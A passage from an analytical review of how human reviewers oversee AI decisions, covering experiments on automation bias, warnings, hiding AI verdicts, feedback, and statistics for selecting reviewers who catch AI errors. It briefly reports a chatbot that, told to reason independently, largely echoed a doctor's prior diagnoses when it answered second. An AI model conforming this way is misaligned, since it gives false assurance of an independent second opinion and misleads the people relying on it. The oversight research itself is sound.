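The simplest measure is to warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. *Check the box!* reports an experiment in which 93 people, mostly students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Five applicants were better suited to the job than the rest, but the dashboard overrated two and underrated another, whose academic title it hadn't recognised. The first screen showed only scores and a few keywords, so participants had to open further pages to find these errors.

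Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
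| Right choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more, at least by some measures. They opened nearly twice as many detailed pages for the first job as people given basic instructions, but they didn't choose significantly better applicants for either job. They also rated their own decisions more highly. Half of the questions in that rating asked how thoroughly they had checked, so part of the increase may reflect the extra checking rather than false confidence. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any of these results.

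The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four right choices out of five.

The researchers also varied how much the dashboard summarised, showing some people one overall percentage for each applicant and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People who saw separate ratings spent longer on the first screen (181 seconds against 106 for the first job), but they didn't open more pages or choose better applicants. In the abstract, the researchers recommend both warnings and less aggregated data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions, but their results support only the claim that warnings lead to somewhat more checking.

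Experiencing a system's errors may work better than reading about them. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, people whose training included system failures relied on the system less afterwards.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A more drastic measure is to withhold the AI's verdict, as DWP does with its risk score. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a version of this at Google DeepMind. They built an AI that fact-checked sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

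Across 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised total accuracy to 89.3%, so raters who were less accurate overall still improved the result.

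Sending only doubtful cases to people saves a lot of work, but it limits how many errors they can catch. These figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors. About 111 of them were among the 280 doubtful sentences, so even perfect reviewers would not have seen the other 125.

The researchers then compared nine kinds of help with the doubtful sentences, in groups of about 72 people. Raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. They did better than raters without help when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong (64% against 62%, a difference that could be chance).

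Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Of the nine kinds of help, only the quotations had a significant overall benefit (p = .023). If none of the nine worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about 19% of the time.

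The benefit also didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who now had more practice, raters without help got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made raters less accurate. Some weaker raters may have dropped out, but practice seems to have helped at least as much as any of the screens.

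In medicine, hiding the verdict may be the wrong approach. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research in *Nature Medicine* in which clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Explanations from language models increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong.

This need not conflict with the DeepMind result. The fact-checker's quotations came word for word from websites, so raters could weigh them without knowing what the AI had concluded, whereas a written explanation is a case for the AI's answer. The clinicians also already had their own evidence in the patient's image. Giving reviewers something to check the output against probably helps.

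### Giving reviewers part of the question

Reviewers might also defer less if they worked on parts of a problem instead of judging the AI's final answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini break each question into about nine smaller ones and answer them. People gave their own answers wherever the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the time. The model then combined all the answers into one.

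The researchers tried this on the questions the model was least sure about. Accuracy rose by 10 points on fact-lookup questions, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very hard academic questions. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

On three sets of questions about detecting deception, accuracy didn't change. The researchers think this is because the model split up the content of a conversation, such as advice about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A similar problem could arise with insurance claims, since every part of a fraudulent claim may look fine by itself.

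These figures come from very few questions. The researchers used only the least certain 10% of most sets, which leaves about 15 questions from GPQA Diamond, so a few answers could account for the whole drop. Across all 952 test questions, the method beat the model alone by only 0.3 points, a difference far too small for a study of this size to detect reliably.

It is also unclear whether the AI influenced people, because one passage in the paper says they saw the model's proposed answers to the smaller questions and another says they did not.

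### Who answers first

Reviewers could also commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which appears to describe the same research as HospiMedica, reports that clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. The researchers had not expected this effect to be so clear in experienced clinicians.

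The experiment with 48 doctors and heart sounds suggests otherwise. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, doctors were right 52% of the time if they had formed their own view first and 65% if they had not. With so few doctors, the gap could be largely chance, so the experiment is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm. One possible explanation is that doctors who had already made the same mistake as the AI felt reassured when it agreed with them, as some of the trivia teams seem to have done.

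Order can affect the AI as well. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports an analysis of 58 cases from another medical trial, in which a chatbot gave its opinion either before or after the doctor. Although the chatbot was told to reason independently, its output fully matched all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first.

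A doctor who receives that kind of confirmation may believe that two independent opinions agree. An organisation that asks reviewers to answer first should therefore keep their answers from the AI until the AI has produced its own. The organisation should also expect reviews to take longer. Among cases that followed the trial's procedure, those in which the chatbot went first took 92 seconds less.

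### Telling reviewers whether they were right

Many reviewers rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong, so they have little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think experiments have the same problem. They re-analysed 74 studies of people working with an AI's help. An earlier meta-analysis of these studies had found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. But the typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback.

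The researchers measured the benefit of working together as, roughly,

g = (performance together − performance of the better one alone) / standard deviation.

A positive value means that the combination beat both the people and the AI. In the 10 studies where people were told the right answer after each decision, the average was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback. The gap was wider when the AI explained its outputs (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Explanations may become useful once people can learn when to believe them.

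None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain this pattern. The evidence for an overall effect is also weak, because the estimated difference of 0.34 has an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, which includes zero.

Reviewers and an AI can also perform better together without the reviewers catching more of its errors. In studies with more detailed data, people who got useful signals learned to go along with an AI that was better than they were, which can reduce false overrides without helping anyone catch errors.

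Feedback works best when it is accurate and prompt, but that is hard to arrange when a decision's results take years to appear. Planted errors avoid this problem because reviewers can be told right away whether they caught them.

### What reviewers gain from agreeing

A better interface does little to stop reviewers from accepting a wrong output when they have a reason to accept it. In an experiment on AI-supported hiring and lending, reviewers followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, and they put their company's interests first. Making the AI's errors easier to see would not have changed those priorities. Choosing people who resist automation bias might not have helped either, because someone can judge an AI's advice independently and still discriminate.

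The law may also discourage overrides. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI face a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. If so, Laux's idea of making overseers liable could backfire, because agreeing with the AI would be safer.

One way to reduce this danger is to hold reviewers responsible for how they checked a case rather than for how it turned out. *Check the box!* cites research in which people performed better when held responsible for how they decided, but not when held responsible for the outcome.

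### Patriot and AEGIS

Organisations also influence reliance through training and standing orders. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify and fire at incoming aircraft and missiles automatically, or leave some or all of these steps to people.

The Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode, partly because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said that crew training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, including two in which it misclassified coalition aircraft and three people died. In some of the incidents, a person had to approve firing and did so based on a wrong identification.

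The Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors work to identify a radar contact and can do so manually even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warns that the identification equipment may malfunction. Even so, in 1988 the Navy's USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

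The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and that people can fail by accepting a wrong output or by disregarding a right one. It also makes it plausible that the Army's training and orders contributed to the errors in Iraq.

The comparison can't show how much they contributed. The disasters happened 15 years apart in different conflicts, and Kahn and colleagues don't compare how often each service's crews made the right decision. The two services also recruit different people, so selection could explain part of the contrast. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it doesn't show what that crew had learned. Even if orders did make the difference, they may only have changed how readily crews trusted the system, not how well crews could tell its right outputs from its wrong ones.

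### Choosing people for a redesigned process

Supporters of selection can reply that a new process works better for some people than for others. Steps that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion were most helpful to those with a high need for cognition. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people were more likely to let it replace theirs. Some people also ignore safeguards. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

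In the recruitment experiment, people who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose more suitable applicants, with a correlation of .49 for the first job and .34 for the second. Since the warning didn't improve people's choices, these correlations probably reflect differences between people more than differences in their instructions. They don't prove that opening pages caused the better choices, because abler people may have been more thorough.

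A redesigned process still needs reviewers, and someone has to choose them. Several supporters of redesign accept this. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and say that organisations may need to requalify them when a system changes. Laux wants a minimum level of competence even where auditors rotate.

Some measures both improve the review process and help with selecting reviewers. *Check the box!* suggests deliberately building errors into a system and pointing out the ones that reviewers miss. This gives reviewers feedback and their employer a record of which errors each reviewer catches. Swaroop and colleagues' software went further by using such a record to decide who saw the AI's recommendations.

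An employer that both designs the review process and selects reviewers should settle the process before testing candidates, because the best reviewer under one process may not be the best under another. Suppose candidate E catches 60% of errors when the screen shows the AI's verdict, while candidate F, who knows the subject better but is easily swayed, catches 45%. When the screen shows only the evidence, E still catches 60% and F catches 75%. If their false override rates are the same, an employer that tests them with the verdict showing and then removes it will have chosen E when F would catch more errors.

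A pilot test can also show whether to spend more effort on redesign or on selection. The organisation could have its current reviewers judge comparable sets of planted errors on the old and new screens, with half starting on each. The average change in catch rates and false override rates would show the effect of the new screen. The differences that remain between reviewers on the new screen, after allowing for chance, would show how much selection could still add. If all the reviewers score within a few points of each other, a better selection test would add little when choosing among people like them.

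## Whether resistance to automation bias is a stable property of a person

Whether employers select reviewers by traits, expertise or scores on planted errors, they expect the people they choose to still be good at resisting automation bias months later, perhaps with a different AI system. If resistance depended mainly on workload or on how someone had slept, the applicants who did best on a test would later do about as well as any other reviewer.

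The employer needs reviewers whose resistance to automation bias is consistent across retests, across tasks and AI systems, and over time. A person can be consistent in one of these ways but not another. For example, someone may get the same score on a retest but do badly with a new AI system, or do well with every system at first but become careless after six months.

For selection to work, the ranking of reviewers has to stay stable, even if their catch rates change. If every reviewer's catch rate fell by 10 points in a year, the organisation would miss more errors, but it would still have hired the right people. It might not have if the best half fell by 20 points and the others stayed the same.

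Inconsistency adds to the ordinary problem of measurement error. The correlation an employer can expect between a test and later performance is

observed r = r between true scores × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the later measure).

Suppose the hiring test and a check a year later each use 20 planted errors and have a reliability of .66. If people's true catch rates on the two occasions correlate at .6, the employer will see a correlation of only about .40.

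### Retaking the same test

Most of the older evidence comes from vigilance tasks, in which people watch a display for rare signals. Thackray and Touchstone reviewed this evidence for the US Federal Aviation Administration because air traffic controllers would have to stay alert while automation did more of their work (*An Exploratory Investigation of Various Assessment Instruments as Correlates of Complex Visual Monitoring Performance*, 1980).

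In an early experiment by Mackworth, people who detected 92% of the signals in the first hour detected 87% over the next three hours. People who detected only 70% in the first hour detected fewer than half over the next three. The gap grew from 22 points to more than 37. If the initial gap had been due to luck, it should have shrunk, because people who were lucky in the first hour would have had only average luck afterwards.

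A headache or poor sleep could explain consistent differences between people within a single session, since it would affect someone for the whole session. Later studies by Jenkins and by Buckner, Harabedian and McGrath are more useful because they found reliable differences across sessions as well as within them.

This is good evidence that people differ consistently in how well they watch for rare events. However, nobody was telling the people tested that there was nothing to see. A reviewer has to notice an error and also disagree with the AI, and willingness to disagree might vary more from day to day than attention does.

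There is less evidence from repeated tests with AI advice. In the alien-medicine puzzles, each person's overreliance rate stayed steady within a single session. The typical experiment that Berger and colleagues re-analysed also had only one session, so it can't show whether the same people would be overreliant a week later.

Even when differences between people are stable, an employer may struggle to predict them from other measures. Thackray and Touchstone describe a study by Waag in which 478 people completed 67 measures before a vigilance task. The measures that helped predict performance had a combined correlation of .40 with the number of signals detected, and none explained more than 4% of the variation on its own. This favours testing people on the task itself.

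### Why a strong bias can be hard to rank people by

An experiment can prove beyond doubt that automation bias exists and still be almost useless for telling who has more of it.

Suppose 100 people each judge 40 cases alone and 40 similar cases with wrong advice. On average they get 70% right alone and 50% with the advice, a drop of 20 points. The true drop varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, so nearly everyone is biased, most of them by 10 to 30 points.

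With so few cases per person, chance adds a standard deviation of about 10.7 points to each person's measured drop. The average over 100 people is still very precise, at about 17 times its standard error. But the reliability of one person's drop is

5² / (5² + 10.7²) ≈ .18,

so more than 80% of the apparent differences between people are due to chance. Raising the reliability to .8 would take over 700 cases of each kind per person.

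Experimenters prefer tasks that affect nearly everyone by a similar amount, because those tasks give clear results with few participants. But that similarity also makes it hard to rank people reliably, a problem psychologists call the reliability paradox. Low reliability therefore doesn't mean that the bias isn't real. It may also explain some failures to find a link between personality and overreliance.

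Measuring bias by subtracting one score from another makes this worse. If the two scores vary equally, then

reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them).

The two scores are likely to be highly correlated, because people who are good at a task alone tend to be good at it with AI too, as the radiologists were. If each score has a reliability of .8 and they correlate at .7, the difference between them has a reliability of only .33.

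An employer can avoid the subtraction by using the catch rate alone. Catch rates also reflect skill at the task, so they probably vary more between people and need fewer cases to measure. But a stable catch rate may only show that skill is stable, which would not reassure an employer who wants to know how someone will respond to a more persuasive AI.

### A different task or AI system

In vigilance research, Buckner, Harabedian and McGrath found that individuals did not perform consistently across different types of task, which made them doubt that there is a general ability to stay vigilant. Later studies found relatively high correlations between tasks, but those tasks were comparable in type and in how hard the signals were to make out.

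If reviewing works the same way, someone good at spotting errors in scans may be no better than average at spotting them in benefit claims. A model update that makes errors subtler could also change which reviewers are best, even though the work looks the same.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), the most relevant modern study, examines whether solving problems well with an AI is a different ability from solving them well alone. It uses data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without a chatbot.

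Comparing raw scores would have been misleading because some questions are harder than others. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In a simplified form, each person has two abilities:

log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − difficulty

log-odds of a right answer with the AI = κ − difficulty

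Here θ is the person's solo ability and κ is their ability with the AI. Working alone, someone with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, but a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The method adjusts for difficulty, so a person who happens to get hard questions doesn't look less able. The full model also estimates the AI's own ability.

There is strong evidence that working with an AI takes a different ability from solving problems alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that treating these as two abilities rather than one improved predictions of people's answers by 50.9 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, about five times the standard error of 10.2. The two abilities can still be related, and according to Riedl and Weidmann, people with high solo ability did best overall, while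 those with low solo ability gained most from the AI.

People who were better at perspective-taking (working out what someone else knows or thinks) did better when working with the AI, but not when working alone. Riedl told his university, Northeastern, "There's no special AI skill", and credited ordinary soft skills. If so, people who are good with one chatbot should be good with others. But Riedl and Weidmann also found that a person's perspective-taking fluctuated from moment to moment, and that this affected the quality of the AI's replies. So at least part of what helps people work with an AI is not a stable trait.

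### One subject and one chatbot per person

Riedl and Weidmann's data cover several kinds of task, including physics and moral reasoning, but each person probably did only one kind. The data seem to come from Chang, Anderson and Hofman's (2025) *ChatBench* experiment, which used the same two chatbots and matching subject areas. Each participant in that experiment got questions in only one subject (maths, physics or moral scenarios) and used only one chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants answered three questions alone and then worked on nine others with the chatbot, which half of the participants did only after committing to their own answer.

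If these are the data, nobody switched from physics to moral dilemmas or from one chatbot to the other. The study could then show that people differ in how well they work with an AI, but not that the same people would perform best with a different subject or system.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that when someone works with only one AI, researchers can't separate that person's general skill with AI from how well they suit that particular system. Someone who does well with GPT-4o might be good with every chatbot, or might just be used to how GPT-4o phrases its answers.

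Within the study, people who gained more on questions the AI could solve alone also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't (correlation .80, interval .53 to .96). This is encouraging for selection because an organisation needs its reviewers most when the AI fails.

But the people who gain most from an AI may not be the best at catching its errors, and as with the radiologists, they need not be the most accurate when using it. Much of the benefit in these experiments came from accepting good help. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, according to Riedl and Weidmann. Someone who accepted every right answer and missed every error could still score well. Participants could also keep asking the chatbot questions, which rewards people who can tell what it has misunderstood. Reviewers who see only a fraud flag or a grade can't ask questions, so they can't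 use that skill.

Calibration, or how well a person's confidence matches their ability, is another personal quality that could matter across systems. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* describes research in which AI helped most when workers were less skilled but well calibrated. Knowing when you are probably right should help you decide when to overrule an AI, but this research also measured how much workers gained from AI rather than how many errors they caught.

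Expertise may not transfer far either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experts over-rely on AI especially when the work is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer has an AI write code in an unfamiliar language. The Greek teachers who readily corrected lenient marks were slower to correct harsh ones from an AI, so even whether the errors are lenient or harsh may matter. An employer therefore has more reason to trust a test that uses its own AI system and cases like its own than a general test of resistance to automation bias.

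### After months in the job

Using AI for a long time might weaken the skills that reviewers need. The most direct evidence is research on misinformation by Rani and colleagues, cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). They found that AI tools can help people detect misinformation in the short term, but after prolonged use the same people detected significantly less of it once they no longer had the tools.

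This matters for reviewing because people who can do a task themselves tend to be better at catching an AI's errors in it. But reviewers normally still have the AI's help, so their poorer performance without it doesn't measure how much the share of errors they catch would fall.

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing AI "degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and know what is going on, so they are least prepared to take over when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill to check the AI's work, and that people who approve one request after another from an AI agent stop paying close attention.

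Their position paper reports no new experiment. The evidence it cites includes studies of reduced critical thinking, programmers' accounts of losing touch with AI-written code, and an early finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had less brain connectivity. The essay finding does not establish that a benefits officer will miss more wrong fraud flags. The argument fits what psychologists know about automation, but the size of the effect on case review is uncertain.

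The argument is also about people on average, and an average decline could make selection either more or less useful. In Mackworth's experiment, weak monitors got worse faster than strong ones. If the same happened over months of reviewing, the benefit of choosing good reviewers at the start would grow. But experts also have more skill to lose, so their advantage could shrink. If an expert's catch rate fell from 80% to 60% while a novice's stayed at 50%, the expert's lead would fall from 30 percentage points to 10.

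Differences can also shrink for better reasons. They did among the airport screeners, who got immediate feedback and, if they detected too few fictional threats, extra training. Where reviewers get such support, an employer's initial choice of reviewers may matter less because weaker ones catch up.

People also become less careful without losing any skill. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, participants said they checked an AI's work more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Other accounts suggest that people sometimes relaxed without noticing at the time.

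These are self-reports, so they can't show how much each influence matters. But they add to the worry that applicants check more carefully in a hiring test than they will at work, because the AI system is still new to them and they haven't had time to relax.

### A study that would settle the question

None of these studies tested the same reviewers with several AI systems and then again months later. Planted errors make such a study feasible. An organisation that already ran the reliance drills Hunter and colleagues propose would mainly need to run them on a fixed schedule and keep each person's results.

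Suppose each reviewer uses three AI systems and sees 20 planted errors from each at the start of the year and every three months until the year ends. Over the five rounds, that makes 300 planted errors per reviewer. If 5% of the test cases contain errors, each reviewer has to check 6,000 cases. At two minutes per case, this takes 200 hours, or less than an hour per working day.

The researchers would have to keep the same versions of the AI systems all year. Otherwise, a reviewer who did worse in June might have faced harder errors. For the same reason, they should assign sets of errors to months at random and in a different order for each reviewer. They should also give each reviewer both quiet and busy weeks.

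They could then divide the variation in catch rates into parts:

catch rate = overall average + person + situation + person × situation + chance.

The person part of the variation in catch rates is how much better or worse someone does than others across all situations. The situation part is how much a particular system, month or busy week raises or lowers everyone's catch rate. The person × situation interaction is how unusually well or badly some people do in particular situations. Chance variation arises because each reviewer sees a limited number of errors, and researchers can estimate it from the binomial formula and subtract it.

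To see what the results would mean, take the earlier assumption that true catch rates differ between reviewers with a standard deviation of 15 points, or a variance of 225. The study might divide it like this, with invented figures:

| Source of differences between reviewers | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 90 | 40% |
| Person × AI system | 70 | 31% |
| Person × month | 40 | 18% |
| Person × AI system × month | 25 | 11% |

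The correlation between two true catch rates is the share of variance they have in common. For the same AI system in different months, it would be (90 + 70)/225, or .71. For different systems in the same month, it would be (90 + 40)/225, or .58. For different systems in different months, the two rates would share only the person part, and the correlation would be 90/225, or .40.

If stable differences between people were by far the largest source of variation in catch rates, an employer would need only one good test at hiring. If the differences between reviewers changed a lot from one AI system to another, it would be better to test people on each system and assign them to the ones they handle best. If those differences changed a lot from month to month, regular retests would be better. If busy weeks lowered everyone's catch rate by more than reviewers typically differ from each other, reducing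 the workload would be a better use of money than a more accurate hiring test.

The calculation assumes that the correlation between two months' measurements is the same however far apart the months are. But the correlation is probably higher after three months than after twelve, so the researchers should also report how quickly it falls as the gap grows.

They should do the same analysis for false overrides and for sensitivity (d′), because a person's general level of suspicion might stay stable for years while their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones changes, or the reverse.

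The researchers could test whether AI use itself causes a loss of skill by randomly assigning half of the reviewers to judge some cases each week without the AI. If those reviewers kept their skill better than the rest, practice would be the likely reason. Without this comparison, the researchers could not tell whether a decline came from AI use or from something else, such as boredom with the job.

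The study would need many reviewers. With 120, a correlation of .40 would have a 95% interval from about .24 to .54, even if every catch rate were measured without error. With 300, the interval would be about .30 to .49. The researchers would also have to follow up reviewers who quit, because if reviewers whose performance drops are more likely to leave, those who remain will look more consistent than reviewers are in general.

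## How much selection improves the detection of AI errors

Even if some reviewers stay better than others for years, selecting them is worthwhile only if they catch noticeably more errors than the people the organisation would otherwise have hired. The gain depends on how well the employer can predict catch rates, how selective it can be, and how much the candidates differ.

### The gain formula

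Personnel psychologists have a standard formula for this, which Brogden published in the 1940s. To derive it, start with one candidate and convert their test score into a standard score, z, which is the number of standard deviations by which they beat the average candidate. If the test has a validity of r, then

expected catch rate = average catch rate + r × z × SD,

where SD is the standard deviation of the candidates' true catch rates.

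Next, average this over everyone the employer hires, so that z becomes z̄, the mean standard score of the new reviewers. Then subtract the average catch rate of all candidates, which is what the employer would get by hiring at random. This leaves

gain = r × z̄ × SD.

z̄ depends on the selection ratio, which is the share of candidates chosen. If scores follow a normal curve, z̄ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by the selection ratio. An employer that wants the top 30% sets the cut-off 0.52 standard deviations above average, where the height is 0.348, so z̄ is 0.348/0.30, or 1.16. If the employer has to take 80% of candidates, z̄ falls to 0.35, because the employer rejects only the lowest-scoring fifth.

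Suppose an employer's candidates have true catch rates that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The employer could select on a trait that correlates weakly with catch rates (r = .20), or on working memory, if the correlation of .43 that Brady and colleagues found with performance using automation also held for catch rates. Or it could use a test with 20 planted errors, whose scores correlate at about .81 with true catch rates (the square root of the test's reliability of .66). These are the gains in percentage points.

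| Share of candidates hired | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait, r = .20 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Working memory, r = .43 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Planted-error test, r = .81 | 21.3 | 14.1 | 9.7 | 4.3 |

If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, an average reviewer catches 25 of them. Reviewers chosen from the top 30% on the weak trait catch fewer than two more, and those chosen from the top 30% on the planted-error test catch seven more. Few employers can do much better by being more selective. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put typical selection ratios between 30% and 70%. At 30%, even a perfect forecast would raise the detection rate by only 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%, so hiring alone can't produce reviewers who catch nearly all the errors.

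### What shrinks the gain

Few employers hire at random, so the gain over their current practice is smaller. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, part of a National Academies review of an American employment test, explains that employers have to subtract the validity of the method they already use. Suppose an employer's interviews correlate at .10 with catch rates, and interview ratings are unrelated to the weak trait. Together, the interviews and the trait correlate at about .22, so the trait raises the correlation by .12 and adds about 2 points instead of 3.5.

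Candidates may also resemble each other because their profession has already selected them. Radiologists have all got through medical school, so their working memory probably varies less than the general public's. Psychologists call this range restriction. If the spread of scores in the pool is a fraction u of the original spread, then

r in the narrower pool = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²).

If the spread in scores is 60% of the original, the correlation falls from .43 to about .27. The spread in catch rates also narrows slightly, to about 14 points, and the gain from choosing the top 30% falls from 7.5 points to 4.5.

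Measuring reviewers' catch rates imprecisely lowers the correlation an employer observes, but not the true gain from selection. If the employer later tests each reviewer with only 20 planted errors, chance reduces the observed correlation between catch rate and working memory from .43 to .35. Chance also widens the observed spread in catch rates from 15 points to about 18.4. Using both observed figures gives the correct gain of 7.5 points, whereas combining .35 with the true spread of 15 points gives only 6.1. Because the observed correlation is weaker, the employer needs about 62 reviewers instead of 40 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

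An employer that tries many tests on a few people can overestimate how much selection will help. Suppose it gives 20 uncorrelated tests to 50 current reviewers, and each test has a true validity of .10. By chance, the best of the 20 will show a validity of about .36 on average. The employer would expect that test to improve detection by more than 6 points, but the actual improvement would be 1.7. Trying the test on a new group of reviewers before using it would reveal the overestimate.

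The 14-point gain from the planted-error test also shrinks if the ranking of reviewers changes after hiring. With the correlations from the previous section's invented breakdown (.71 for the same AI system in a later month, .40 for a different system), the gain would be about 10 points with the same system and under 6 with a different one.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, slightly optimistic values for each can greatly inflate the result. In the 1980s, John Hunter estimated that employers using the US Employment Service could gain nearly $80 billion a year from ability testing. He assumed a validity of .5, a spread in productivity worth 40% of wages, and a selection ratio of 10%. The National Academies committee thought a validity of .2 and a spread of 20% more realistic, doubted that employers could reject nine applicants in ten, and estimated the gain at $1.5 billion to $10 billion.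 It considered even that range highly speculative.

### How well selection methods work in general

Researchers often correct for range restriction by running the formula in reverse, which would turn .27 back into .43. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that their field has made this correction far too freely. Researchers based its size on studies that tested applicants and then followed those who were hired, where restriction can be severe. But about 80% of studies tested current employees, and employers had almost never used the test being studied to hire them, so there was usually little restriction to correct.

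These are some of the older and newer estimates of how well selection methods predict overall job performance.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | .54 | .33 |
| General mental ability | .51 | .31 |
| Conscientiousness | .31 | .21 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |
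| Years of experience | .18 | .07 |

Most of the methods at the top of the revised ranking are specific to the job. General ability and personality tests rank lower. Validity varies widely around the averages. Structured interviews average .42, but the middle 80% of estimated validities run from .18 to .66, so an employer can't count on getting .42.

Sackett and colleagues also cite a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, which puts the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at only .23. If that is right, the figure of .40 or more that Brady and colleagues quoted is well out of date. Critics reply that hiring can narrow the range of scores among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues accept this in principle, but calculate that it matters only when the employer rejected nearly all applicants and chose among them using something very similar to the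 test. The dispute continues, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports the use of ability tests in hiring.

A planted-error test's correlation of .81 is with what the test itself measures, at the time of the test. A planted-error test is a kind of work sample, and work samples average .33, but that average comes from studies predicting overall job performance, which supervisors usually judge and which also includes things like teamwork. A planted-error test should predict catch rates better than that. If it did no better, it would add under 6 points, so the 14 points are best seen as an upper limit.

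### Overall performance and catch rate

None of these validities is a correlation with catch rate, and neither is the .43 for working memory. The difference matters because a reviewer's overall accuracy depends mostly on the cases the AI gets right. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and an override always flips the decision, then

accuracy = 0.05 × catch rate + 0.95 × (1 − false override rate).

Suppose reviewers' catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and their false override rates have one of 3 points. A difference of one standard deviation in catch rate changes accuracy by only 0.75 points, while the same difference in false override rate changes it by 2.85. If the two rates are unrelated, accuracy correlates with catch rate at only about .25. A trait that correlates with accuracy at .43, and is related to catch rate only through accuracy, then correlates with catch rate at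 about .11. Selecting the top 30% of reviewers on that trait raises the average catch rate by 1.9 points, compared with 7.5 if the trait correlated with catch rate itself at .43.

Selecting reviewers for accuracy could even lower the catch rate. If differences in general suspicion make the two rates correlate at .5, accuracy correlates at −.26 with catch rate, so selecting for accuracy lowers the average catch rate by about 2 points.

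In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the crowdworkers were more accurate with the AI than the tutors were, but they missed more of its errors. An employer that chose between the two groups by their accuracy with the AI would therefore have picked the crowdworkers.

### How much reviewers really differ

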